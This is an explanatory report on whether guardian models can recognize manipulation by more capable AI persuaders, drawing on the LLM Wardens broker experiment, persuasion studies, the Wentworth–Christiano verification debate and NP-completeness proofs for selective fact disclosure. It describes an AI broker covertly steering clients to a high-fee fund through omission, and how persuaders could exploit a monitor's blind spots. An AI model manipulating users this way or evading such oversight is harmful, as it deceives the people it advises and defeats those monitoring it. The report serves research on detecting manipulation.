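# Is Recognizing Manipulation Computationally Easier Than Producing It?

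## What it means to recognize manipulation, and why people compare it to checking a proof

AI systems now advise people on purchases, investments and other decisions, and can also steer them. One proposed protection is a second AI system that reads the conversation and warns the user. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built a small test of this idea in *LLM Wardens*. A client who wants the highest return discusses three simulated funds with an AI broker and then chooses one. The funds differ in their odds and in the fee the broker earns. The researchers told the broker to push a particular high-fee fund that is not the client's best choice. A second, weaker model reads every message but cannot see the broker's instructions or private reasoning. After each of the broker's messages, it can send the client a private note, but it cannot block anything.

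In one of these conversations, the client kept defending a fund called Anchor because it had a higher expected value. The broker kept returning to a fund called Harbor and emphasized its floor and ceiling, the least and most it could pay. The second model warned the client about this and advised sticking to the calculation.

The broker is a persuader, an AI system that tries to change what a user believes or decides, possibly for a hidden goal. The second model is a guardian (Wachowiak and colleagues call it a "warden"). The question is how much more capable than the guardian a persuader can be before the guardian fails to recognize its manipulation. If recognizing manipulation takes as much skill as producing it, every stronger persuader requires an equally strong guardian, and users would have to question that guardian's aims too. If recognition is easier, an older and better understood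 model might be enough. The guardian's warnings cut this broker's success rate by 45 percentage points, but a single experiment cannot show how far the result generalizes.

People who hope that manipulation is easier to recognize than to produce compare recognizing it to checking a mathematical proof, which may take an afternoon even if the proof took years to find. Whether the comparison holds depends on what manipulation is and on what makes a proof easy to check.

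### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by misrepresenting information or by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (decision-making shortcuts), in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Plenty of manipulation is not deceptive in this sense, since someone can play on a friend's guilt without saying anything untrue.

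El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking, which means omitting or selectively sharing relevant information, as a mechanism of AI persuasion. This report therefore uses "manipulation" to include influence that works by withholding facts.

Manipulation is hard to recognize from a text alone when it works by omission. Suppose a client can choose between Anchor, which pays 100 tokens with probability 0.6 and 20 otherwise, and Harbor, which pays 50 or 60 with equal probability. Anchor's expected value is 68 tokens and Harbor's is 55. A broker might write, "Harbor has never paid less than 50. Anchor can leave you with 20." Both sentences are true. The message is manipulative if the client wants the highest average return and the broker doesn't mention the averages or a fee, but it is good advice for a client who needs at least 50 tokens to pay the rent. The wording is the same in both cases,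 which differ in the client's goal, the broker's aim and the facts the broker left out.

Jones and Bergen (2024) say in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction between the two is "hard to sustain in practice", because real influence mixes them. A fitness coach may cite good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

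Philosophers have not agreed on a test either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that some philosophers doubt it has a definition at all. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. That fits framing effects (patients seem more willing to have an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate), but it fits nagging and guilt trips poorly because almost everyone notices them. A variant says that the intention must be hidden, so a guardian with the full transcript could still lack the intention it needs to know to recognize manipulation.

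AI systems raise a further problem, because it is unclear whether they have intentions at all. Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this. Researchers can drop intention from the definition and count any output that misleads, though this lumps random errors together with strategic ones. Or they can define intention through behaviour and training, for instance by asking whether a system misleads selectively when it has an incentive to. The broker is an easy case, because the researchers wrote its hidden goal into its instructions. If a system had instead picked up its tendency to steer people from training, an investigator would have no such instruction to find.

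People can still spot a crude guilt trip without a theory of manipulation. But for these reasons, a guardian often needs more than the text to recognize manipulation.

### Finding, checking and certificates

Computer scientists distinguish precisely between finding an answer and checking one. In a Sudoku, the solver completes a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. To check a filled-in grid, a person looks through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and compares the grid with the digits printed at the start. Finding the solution can be much harder. A puzzle with 50 empty cells has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Good solving methods rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every grid as the grids grow.

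Growth is the thing to watch. In a larger Sudoku with n² rows and n² columns, checking the groups takes about 3n⁴ look-ups, which is a polynomial in the size of the grid. Polynomial growth is the theorist's stand-in for "fast", and the main classes of problem rest on it:

- **P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- **NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a checker can confirm in polynomial time with a certificate, a reasonably short piece of extra information. "Does this grid have a solution?" is in NP, and the filled-in grid is the certificate.
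- **coNP** is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers a checker can confirm in that way. "Is this grid impossible to solve?" is in coNP, since a filled-in grid proves that the answer is no.

Now suppose the grid is impossible. If the printed digits include two 5s in one row, those two digits prove it. Most impossible grids have no such obvious conflict, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for all of them. Someone can prove that a grid is solvable by showing one solution, but the claim that no solution exists is about every possible filling.

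Two cautions apply when extending this to manipulation. First, most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so the general claim that finding is harder than checking is a conjecture, though a very well supported one. Second, NP-hardness describes the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-hard, yet a laptop solves a newspaper Sudoku in an instant. Similarly, a proof that composing the most misleading possible message is NP-hard would not show that an AI broker struggles to mislead an ordinary client. If detection were proved NP-hard, a guardian could still do well on most of the messages it receives, though that is less reassuring when an opponent chooses the messages and can search for the hard cases.

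### Four recognition tasks

"Recognizing manipulation" can refer to at least four tasks. They require different knowledge, and a guardian might be good at one and useless at another.

*Predicting whether a message will persuade* means, in this case, estimating whether the client will switch to Harbor after reading about its floor. The guardian needs to know a good deal about the client, but not whether Harbor is a good fund, since honest arguments persuade people too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to separate this task from detecting manipulation. The researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked with an AI model that had a covert goal, while a control group read static information cards. In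 one condition the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues; in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how far participants' beliefs and behaviour moved. A guardian that counts manipulative cues perfectly could therefore still be poor at predicting which messages will persuade.

Wachowiak and colleagues asked their guardian, roughly, to *judge from the message whether it manipulates*. They prompted it to look for tactics such as false urgency, guilt and rising pressure after resistance, and it can catch a broker who uses them openly. It also flagged exchanges that were not manipulative. When an honest broker recommended Anchor, the guardian sent the client a warning that the broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor" and had asked a leading question. Both observations may well have been true,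 but a broker who persistently recommends the best fund looks a lot like one who persistently recommends the worst, unless the reader knows which fund is best.

Confirming a fault can be easy once someone has pointed it out. Suppose a colleague hands the guardian a note: "The broker called Harbor the better choice for returns. Work out the averages." Using the payoff table from the invented example, the guardian gets 68 against 55 after a few lines of arithmetic. Confirming an omission can be nearly as easy. If the colleague instead writes, "The broker earns more on Harbor and never mentioned it", the guardian looks up the fees and searches the transcript. A model far weaker than the broker can do either check.

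*Certifying that there is no fault* requires the guardian to vouch for the whole conversation. Every figure must be right, no relevant fact may be missing, and the wording must not exploit any of the client's biases. No single observation can establish all this, although finding one fault would refute it. A client could easily mistake the guardian's silence for certification.

The comparison with checking a proof applies to confirming a fault. Let *m* be the conversation, *w* an alleged fault, and R(*m*, *w*) a quick test of whether the fault is real. "This conversation contains a fault" then means that some *w* passes the test, which has the form of an NP problem with *w* as the certificate. "This conversation contains no hidden fault" means that every possible *w* fails, which has the form of a coNP problem. Both assume that a quick test exists. One plainly exists for a false statement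 about a fund's average return, but it is much less clear what R would be for an appeal to guilt, or for a missing fact that appears in no record the guardian can consult.

A more serious gap in the analogy is that a mathematician publishes a proof so that people will believe the theorem, whereas a manipulator has no reason to supply the certificate, which is evidence against the manipulator. The broker may willingly document other facts, such as the exact size of Harbor's floor, but confirming them brings the guardian no closer to the undisclosed fee. Someone else has to point out the fault, such as a rival adviser or an auditor, or the guardian has to find it. When the guardian has to search, the ease of confirming a fault is no longer a good guide to how hard its job is.

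That does not prove that the guardian has the harder task. Some faults are easy to see, and the persuader must also search for a message that persuades the client and gets past the guardian. The definitions of P and NP do not determine which search is harder.

### How strong persuaders are now

The best current measure of persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint released in June by a team centred on the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI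 about a non-political topic.

The AI systems beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

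These results are about persuasion in general. The researchers prompted the models to supply information and did not ask them to manipulate. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI's effect on attitudes dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those surveyed again five to ten months later. An unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which were accurate, a finding directly relevant to recognizing manipulation. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

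Hackenburg and colleagues identified the false claims with an automated procedure that extracts each claim from a conversation and checks it by web search. A guardian could run a similar procedure and check claims faster than any human reader could. This would help it catch misstatements but not omissions, because the procedure only checks claims that appear in the conversation.

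## The dispute over whether verification is easier than generation

A person checking all of the roughly 37 factual claims in one of those conversations would probably need longer than the AI took to write them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei treats fact-checking as an exception to a pattern he considers widespread, in which tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His examples include sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. He also grants that some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about equal effort to solve and to verify, and that others take far longer to verify. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

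Wei adds that people can often make checking easier by doing some work in advance. For example, anyone with the answer key can trivially check an answer to a competition maths problem. A guardian's answer key would be a table of the funds' payoffs, odds and fees. With that table, the guardian can quickly check a claim about returns. Without it, the same model can judge the claim only by the broker's wording.

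Some plans for AI safety rest on the broader claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* proposes to automate most research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and have people concentrate on evaluating the results, on the grounds that evaluation is "a lot easier". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the general claim in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). A long argument followed in the comments, much of it between Wentworth and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. They were discussing delegating work to AI systems, not manipulation, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a guardian.

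### The halting example

Wentworth argues that people who have thought hard about P and NP get the intuition that verification is easier than generation from working on NP problems, which theorists selected for easy checking. He thinks this experience shows only that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy, which he calls a less impressive claim.

He then gives a problem where verification is harder than generation. Writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" will do. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

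The proof starts by assuming that there is a perfect checker H, which correctly determines whether any program *p* halts on any input *x*. A programmer could then use H to write a new program, D, which takes a program *p* and runs H to check whether *p* halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong in either case, so no perfect checker exists.

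The programmer needed H to write D. D therefore loosely resembles an adaptive persuader that someone has trained or adjusted against the particular guardian it faces. The resemblance is limited, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, and nobody expects a guardian to be perfect. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and that programmers can write code so that it is easier to verify. One commenter under Wentworth's post noted that a program with no loops or recursive calls obviously halts. So the trivial programs that make generation look easy are also trivial to check. The halting example refutes the claim that verification is always easier than generation, but it is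 weak evidence about ordinary cases.

### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Christiano replied that most people's intuition that verification is easier than generation comes from everyday work, not from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He also thought that the halting example only works if the checker agrees to rule on borderline cases. For comparison, someone asked to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches. If they deliver one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a customer who orders a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can send it back.

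A guardian that followed this policy would warn about every message that wasn't clearly fine, including many honest ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and that the guardian finds 40 of those unclear, along with 285 (30%) of the 950 honest messages. It then sends 325 warnings, and 285 of them (88%) are about honest messages. A client who obeys every warning loses 30% of the honest advice, while a client who notices how often the warnings are wrong will probably start ignoring them. The warning about the honest broker showed that such false positives happen, and Wachowiak and colleagues also measured the harm they cause.

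Little is lost by sending the sand back, because the maker can easily add more. A guardian can similarly ask for a clearer message instead of rejecting the unclear one, for example by writing, "Please give the average return and your fee for all three funds." An honest broker can answer in a line or two. A dishonest broker has to disclose the fee, lie about something the guardian may be able to look up, or refuse, which is also informative. Another commenter mentioned a precedent in web design. Most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They offer a simpler format that is much easier to keep harmless.

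This works for funds because a clear message exists. It would work much less well in a conversation about immigration policy or leaving a partner, where good advice consists largely of judgements that nobody can put in a table.

The policy of rejecting unclear messages also has a gap that a skilled persuader would aim for. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), divided hard-to-verify work into cases where the reviewer is unsure and cases where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The policy addresses only the first kind, so it does not stop a misleading message that seems perfectly clear.

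### Confirming a fault that someone has pointed out

Christiano's other main argument has held up better. Wentworth had claimed that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem. He said this was because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while a defender has to cover everything. But he argued that once somebody has found the flaw, other people can usually confirm it without much trouble. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. He asked for a counterexample, a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

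This suggests dividing the work so that the guardian searches for faults and the user confirms them, for instance by looking up a fee that the broker left out. The user doesn't have to trust the guardian's judgement or aims, and can dismiss a warning about fees if the fees turn out to be equal. False positives therefore do less damage than when the user simply obeys the guardian, provided the warning names something the user can check. A warning that the broker is "consistently emphasizing" one fund doesn't help much.

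In software, people can also settle disputes by demonstration. Christiano noted that if Alice says she has found a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can demonstrate it by attacking the system. A client can settle a dispute about a fee or an average in a similar way, but there is no comparable test for an appeal to guilt. Even after the guardian quotes the sentence and the client rereads it, they may still disagree about whether it was unfair pressure.

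Wentworth argued that because juries are notoriously unreliable, there must be cases in which one lawyer points out a real flaw in the other's argument and an ordinary person still can't verify it. Another commenter objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as courts explaining the criteria badly or jurors deciding to ignore them. This is a good objection, and it makes the jury example weak evidence. Still, a client who hears a broker and a guardian disagree is in much the same position as a juror, especially if the broker can answer the guardian's warning. Researchers who study debate between AI systems have also encountered wrong arguments in which nobody can find the flaw.

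The larger limitation is that someone still has to search for the faults. Christiano expected AI systems to help people with oversight. His argument supports the claim that people could use what those systems find, but not that a weaker model will find what a stronger one has hidden. Confirming a series of faults also doesn't guarantee that none remain. One commenter described a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it and the AI looks again, and asked how this could ever justify trusting the AI's report that everything is fine. Another compared the problem to coNP, using the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message.

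### Choosing which problems to compare

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought that Wentworth had given P ≠ NP too little weight. P and NP are classes of decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions. A decision problem can have many proof systems, which are rules about what counts as a proof that the answer is yes. In a badly chosen proof system, proofs may well be harder to verify than to generate. But Kosoy argued that verifying cannot be harder than generating if the decision problem stays fixed and the checker may use any valid proof system.

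Kosoy starts with any proof system S₁ for the problem and an algorithm A that takes an input *x* and finds an S₁-proof if there is one. She then defines a second proof system, S₂, in which every proof is the empty string. To verify *x* in S₂, the checker runs A(*x*) and accepts if A finds an S₁-proof. Verification in S₂ therefore takes no more computation than generation in S₁. In other words, a checker who can solve the problem can ignore the proof and solve it from scratch. Kosoy says this is only the trivial fact that P is contained in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems, verification is tractable in some proof system while generation is intractable in all of them.

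Her result does apply to a guardian that checks recommendations. For example, the guardian may need to check whether Harbor is the fund with the highest average return. If it has the payoff table and could advise the client by itself, checking the broker's answer takes no more work than giving the advice, however eloquent the broker is.

The advantage of checking a proof over finding one doesn't carry over to judging whether a message manipulates, because the persuader chooses the message rather than searching for a proof about a message somebody else chose. Another commenter's example of semiprimes (numbers that are the product of two primes) fits this situation better. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 in a minute to get 8,051, but a person who sees only 8,051 has to search for the factors, and for numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows a fast way to do so on an ordinary computer. The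 person who did the multiplication already had the factors, just as a broker who writes a message around a hidden fee already knows about the fee. The guardian may be even worse off than the person factoring a number. Enough computing time will reveal the factors of 8,051, because the number determines them, but no amount of computing will recover a fee that appears nowhere in the transcript.

When it has the necessary facts, a guardian would therefore do better to check whether the recommendation is right for the client than to look for suspicious wording.

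### When an adversary chooses the cases

Wentworth did not accept that the sand pile refuted his example. He answered that verification becomes hard when a checker has to work for every possible input, which matters most when an adversary chooses the inputs. Such an adversary looks for cases that fool both the checking procedure and the person relying on it, so nobody thinks to ask for a taller pile. He thought verification looked easy in Christiano's everyday examples because people tolerate missed errors. He argued that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review a paper if overlooking an error carried a death sentence, and that catching fraud is easier than committing it only because nobody expects investigators to catch all of it.

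Christiano replied that under such a penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful probability of catching fraud. Whether that is enough for a guardian depends on who is relying on it. Suppose a guardian catches 30% of manipulative conversations. That is poor protection for clients, who would get no warning in 70% of them. But a regulator who uses the guardian to review ten manipulative conversations from the same broker has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of catching at least one.

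But the regulator's figure assumes that the ten results are independent. A broker that has found a blind spot can use the same trick ten times, in which case the tenth review adds almost nothing to the first. Wentworth's point about adversaries weakens the optimistic case most here, because a guardian's success rate on unselected messages is a poor guide to its success rate on messages a persuader selected to get past it.

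Wentworth also doubted that Christiano could learn much from the lack of known counterexamples. People would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't recognize even with help, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that such flaws don't exist. Christiano answered that researchers can look for flaws that are hard but not impossible to recognize, such as those that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to confirm. They can also try to construct hard examples themselves and work in domains where the truth eventually comes out.

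A log of the manipulation a guardian has caught doesn't show what it missed. Testers can count the misses if they plant the manipulation themselves, as Wachowiak and colleagues did with their broker. But this only measures how often the guardian misses the kinds of manipulation that the test broker can produce, and a more capable broker may produce others.

### Easier and easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that his underlying disagreement with Christiano was about whether verification is generally easy. He expected that if he researched any of the things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly positioned screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle, but the soreness comes much later and the cause isn't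 obvious. Since buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

Several commenters objected that this was a different claim. A buyer who misses some of a refrigerator's defects can still judge a refrigerator far more easily than build a better one. One commenter said the post misdescribed Christiano's views. Christiano didn't reply. According to a comment in a newer copy of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after he started working for the US government. The post is therefore better evidence of Wentworth's views than of Christiano's.

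The commenters were right about the distinction, but it doesn't guarantee users a guardian that works, because recognizing a certain trick could be easier than inventing it and still be too hard for a small model. Wentworth argued in the comments that if safety depends on even one property that is hard to verify, with strategic deception as a candidate, verifying all the others isn't enough. A commenter replied that strategic deception is a large set of features, and that verifying the ones people can check gives some evidence about how dangerous a system is. If a guardian catches a broker inventing a deadline, it has learned that the broker can't be trusted, even if it misses subtler tricks. But finding no crude tactics doesn't show that the broker is honest, since it may be skilled enough to manipulate users without them.

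Wentworth said that he still believed P ≠ NP, but that most real-world problems are outside NP. For example, he has no idea how to write a formal test for whether a particular refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. A mathematical proof from an AI system wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. Another commenter thought that complexity theory was the wrong tool for this case. A problem outside NP is still a well-defined computation, and for many such problems people can describe a method that would work given enough time. But nobody can describe a method for choosing the best refrigerator, because nobody has specified what "best" means.

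The client in the broker experiment wanted the highest return, so choosing a fund took only arithmetic. A real client who wants "a comfortable retirement without too much worry" gives the guardian nothing to calculate. The guardian then lacks the quick test R(*m*, *w*), and a larger or faster guardian would lack it too. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he is most optimistic about automating the kinds of research that people can evaluate through empirical feedback or formal methods.

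The same distinction affects how easily developers can train a persuader or a guardian. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result is closely tied to quality, and solutions can be ranked. In the broker example, whether the client chose Harbor is recorded as soon as the conversation ends, and a developer with simulated clients could collect thousands of such results. No such record shows whether a message was manipulative. Wei doesn't discuss persuasion, but if his law is right, a persuader should be easier to train than a guardian that judges messages by their wording. A guardian that checks recommendations against known payoffs and fees doesn't have this disadvantage,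 because its developer already knows the correct answers.

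## A proof that finding a persuasive selection of facts is NP-complete

The theorems in that dispute were about other subjects, such as halting programs and factoring. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offered one about persuasion itself. He asked why persuasion has always taken so much skilled human labour. By an often-cited 1995 estimate, it makes up a quarter of GDP, counting law, advertising, politics, public relations and similar work. He answered that persuasive messages are hard to find but easy to accept once somebody else has found them.

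The persuader in his model never lies. It only chooses which true facts to report, so the theorem is about persuasion by omission.

### Choosing which true facts to report

The model starts with a list of possible states of the world and the probability π that a listener gives to each. A claim E is the set of states in which it is true, and a fact is the set of states that are still possible once the listener knows it. The persuader holds a collection of facts F and reports a selection R of them. The listener rules out every state that conflicts with a reported fact. The listener's new belief in the claim, π(E|R), is the total probability of the remaining states in E divided by the total probability of all the remaining states.

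Wojtowicz calls the resulting decision problem informational persuasion. Given the facts F, a claim E and a threshold p, is there a selection R with π(E|R) ≥ p?

Here is an invented example. Someone has stolen the cash box from an office, and eight people had a key. The thief is person 8. The persuader wants the listener to suspect two siblings, persons 1 and 2, so E = {1, 2}. The listener starts out thinking that all eight are equally likely, which puts the belief in E at 25%. The persuader knows three facts:

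- A: the thief wears glasses, which fits {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}.
- B: the thief left by car, which fits {1, 6, 7, 8}.
- C: the thief left a small footprint, which fits {2, 3, 8}.

All three facts are true, since each of them fits person 8. The persuader can report any combination of them:

| Facts reported | People still possible | Belief that a sibling did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 8 | 25% |
| A | 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 20% |
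| B | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 25% |
| C | 2, 3, 8 | 33% |
| A and B | 1, 8 | 50% |
| A and C | 3, 8 | 0% |
| B and C | 8 | 0% |
| A, B and C | 8 | 0% |

If the threshold is 50%, only A and B together reach it, which is not obvious from the facts taken one at a time. A alone makes the listener less suspicious of the siblings and B alone changes nothing, but together they double the suspicion. C is the most persuasive single fact, but a persuader who starts with C cannot get past 33%, because adding either of the others clears the siblings completely. Wojtowicz traces the difficulty to this kind of interaction, in which "each new fact casts every other fact in a new light".

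Three facts allow only eight selections, so a person can try them all. With 20 facts there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 selections, and each additional fact doubles the number. The theorem implies that no method is fast on every such problem unless P = NP, although a clever method might avoid trying every selection, as good Sudoku methods do.

### Why the check is quick and the search is hard

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and NP-hard. Informational persuasion is in NP because the selection R is a certificate. Anyone who receives R can cross out the conflicting states, add up the remaining probabilities, divide, and compare the result with p. For A and B in the example, this means looking up two facts for each of eight people and working out 1/2.

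For the other half, Wojtowicz used a reduction from exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. In an exact cover puzzle, the task is to decide whether some of the sets in a given list together contain every element of another list exactly once. In Sudoku, for example, the elements are requirements, such as "the top row must contain a 5", and each possible entry in the grid is a set that meets four of them (one each for its cell, row, column and box). The reduction is a recipe that quickly turns any exact cover puzzle into a persuasion problem with the same answer. A fast method for persuasion would therefore also give a fast method for exact cover, and so for every problem in NP.

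Wojtowicz's recipe contained a mistake, which Grastien (2025) noticed in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*. The recipe set the threshold p to 1, so the listener had to become certain of the claim, and this version of the problem is easy. Reporting another fact can only remove states, so if any selection removes every state outside E, reporting all the facts does too. The persuader only has to check that one selection. Because this version is easy, a correct proof that it is NP-complete would have shown that P = NP. A persuader also couldn't use this version to deceive anyone, because no true fact removes the true state, so a listener in this model can become certain of E only if E is true.

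The error was to treat sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no element common to all three, and together they contain 1, 2 and 3. That was enough for Wojtowicz's recipe to produce a persuasion problem with the answer "yes". But any two of these sets overlap, and no selection of them is an exact cover.

Grastien replaced the recipe with one whose threshold is slightly above 1/2. It builds a persuasion problem from four kinds of states:

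- One state inside E and one outside it, each with probability 1/3. No fact can remove them.
- A "penalty" state outside E for every element of the puzzle.
- A much less likely "bonus" state inside E for every case of an element belonging to a set. An element that is in two sets has two bonus states.

Each set in the puzzle has one corresponding fact. Reporting that fact helps the persuader by removing the penalty states of all the elements in the set, but it also hurts a little by removing the set's own bonus states. The persuader therefore wants to remove every penalty while losing as few bonuses as possible.

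Suppose the puzzle has *n* elements and *m* bonus states. Grastien gives each bonus state the probability *y* = 1/(3*m*(1 + 2*n*)) and each penalty state the probability 2*my*, so that a single penalty weighs twice as much as all the bonuses together. If even one penalty remains, the states outside E have a probability of at least 1/3 + 2*my* and those inside E have at most 1/3 + *my*, which keeps the listener's belief below 1/2. To get above that, the persuader has to choose sets that contain every element. Removing each element's penalty costs at least one bonus, so the persuader loses at least *n* bonuses in total, and loses exactly *n* only if no element is in two of the chosen sets. Grastien sets the threshold at the belief that results from losing exactly *n*:

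τ = (1/3 + (*m* − *n*)*y*) / (2/3 + (*m* − *n*)*y*)

An exact cover reaches this threshold, and any other selection falls short.

A small puzzle with elements 1, 2 and 3 and sets {1, 2}, {3} and {2, 3} illustrates the margins. Here *n* = 3 and *m* = 5. If the total probability is divided into 105 equal parts, each of the two permanent states gets 35 parts, each penalty gets 10 and each bonus gets 1. The threshold is 37/72, or about 51.4%.

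| Sets whose facts the persuader reports | Parts left inside E | Parts left outside E | Belief in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 38 | 45 | 45.8% |
| {3} and {2, 3} | 37 | 45 | 45.1% |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 36 | 35 | 50.7% |
| All three | 35 | 35 | 50.0% |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 37 | 35 | 51.4% |

Only {1, 2} with {3} contains each element exactly once, and only that selection reaches the threshold. With Grastien's correction, the theorem holds.

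### What the quick check establishes

The quick check that puts this problem in NP establishes that a selection persuades, but not that it is fair, because the formula π(E|R) contains only the reported facts. A listener who hears A and B and concludes that there is a 50% chance that a sibling stole the money has done the arithmetic correctly, even though the siblings are innocent. An honest report that raised the listener's belief by the same amount would also pass the check, so it can't be used to judge whether a message manipulates.

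Wojtowicz uses the asymmetry to explain why people accept persuasion even when all the relevant information is public. If combining facts into a persuasive case is hard, most people won't have done it themselves, but they can follow the case once a lawyer or a politician presents it. He applies the same reasoning to stories and other frames that highlight some public facts over others. This plausibly explains why a good argument can be new to someone who already had access to everything in it. The asymmetry doesn't protect the listener, because the argument is effective precisely because it is easy to follow.

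The listener in the model also takes the report at face value. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a similar receiver, who processes the displayed evidence carefully but does not consider how the advocates selected it. A fully rational receiver would also draw conclusions from what the advocates withheld.

The stolen cash box example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the listener knows that the persuader has measured a footprint and wants to blame the siblings. After hearing A and B, the listener has only persons 1 and 8 left as suspects. If person 1 were the thief, the footprint would have been large. The persuader would surely have reported that, because it would have ruled out person 8 and made the listener certain that a sibling did it. The silence about the footprint therefore points to person 8, and the listener's belief that a sibling did it should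 fall from 50% to zero.

This inference takes very little computation, but the listener has to know both what the persuader wants and that the persuader has the measurement, since a persuader without a footprint measurement would be silent too. A guardian that doesn't know a broker's aims can at least be sure that the broker knows its own fee, so it has a reason to ask if the broker doesn't mention the fee.

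### A guardian with all the facts, and a guardian without them

Wojtowicz and Grastien consider only a persuader and its listener. Adding a guardian to their model gives two further results, both worked out for this report.

First, a guardian who holds all the facts can easily expose a selective report. It computes π(E|F), the belief that all the facts support, and compares this with π(E|R), without needing to search for the persuader's selection or work out why it was effective. In the example, the full set of facts leaves only person 8, so the guardian can tell the listener that the evidence supports a belief of 0%, not 50%. With 20 facts and 1,000 listed states, the calculation takes at most 20,000 look-ups and some addition, while a persuader who tried every selection would have to check more than a million.

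A more capable persuader may find a selection that a weaker one would miss, but it cannot change π(E|F) if it doesn't control which facts the guardian receives. In that case, a simple program could protect a listener from an extremely capable persuader.

The two figures can differ even when the persuader isn't being manipulative. Wojtowicz points out that people often have to be selective, as when an employer asks for no more than three letters of recommendation. But the guardian can give the client the figure based on all the facts without settling whether the persuader meant to mislead.

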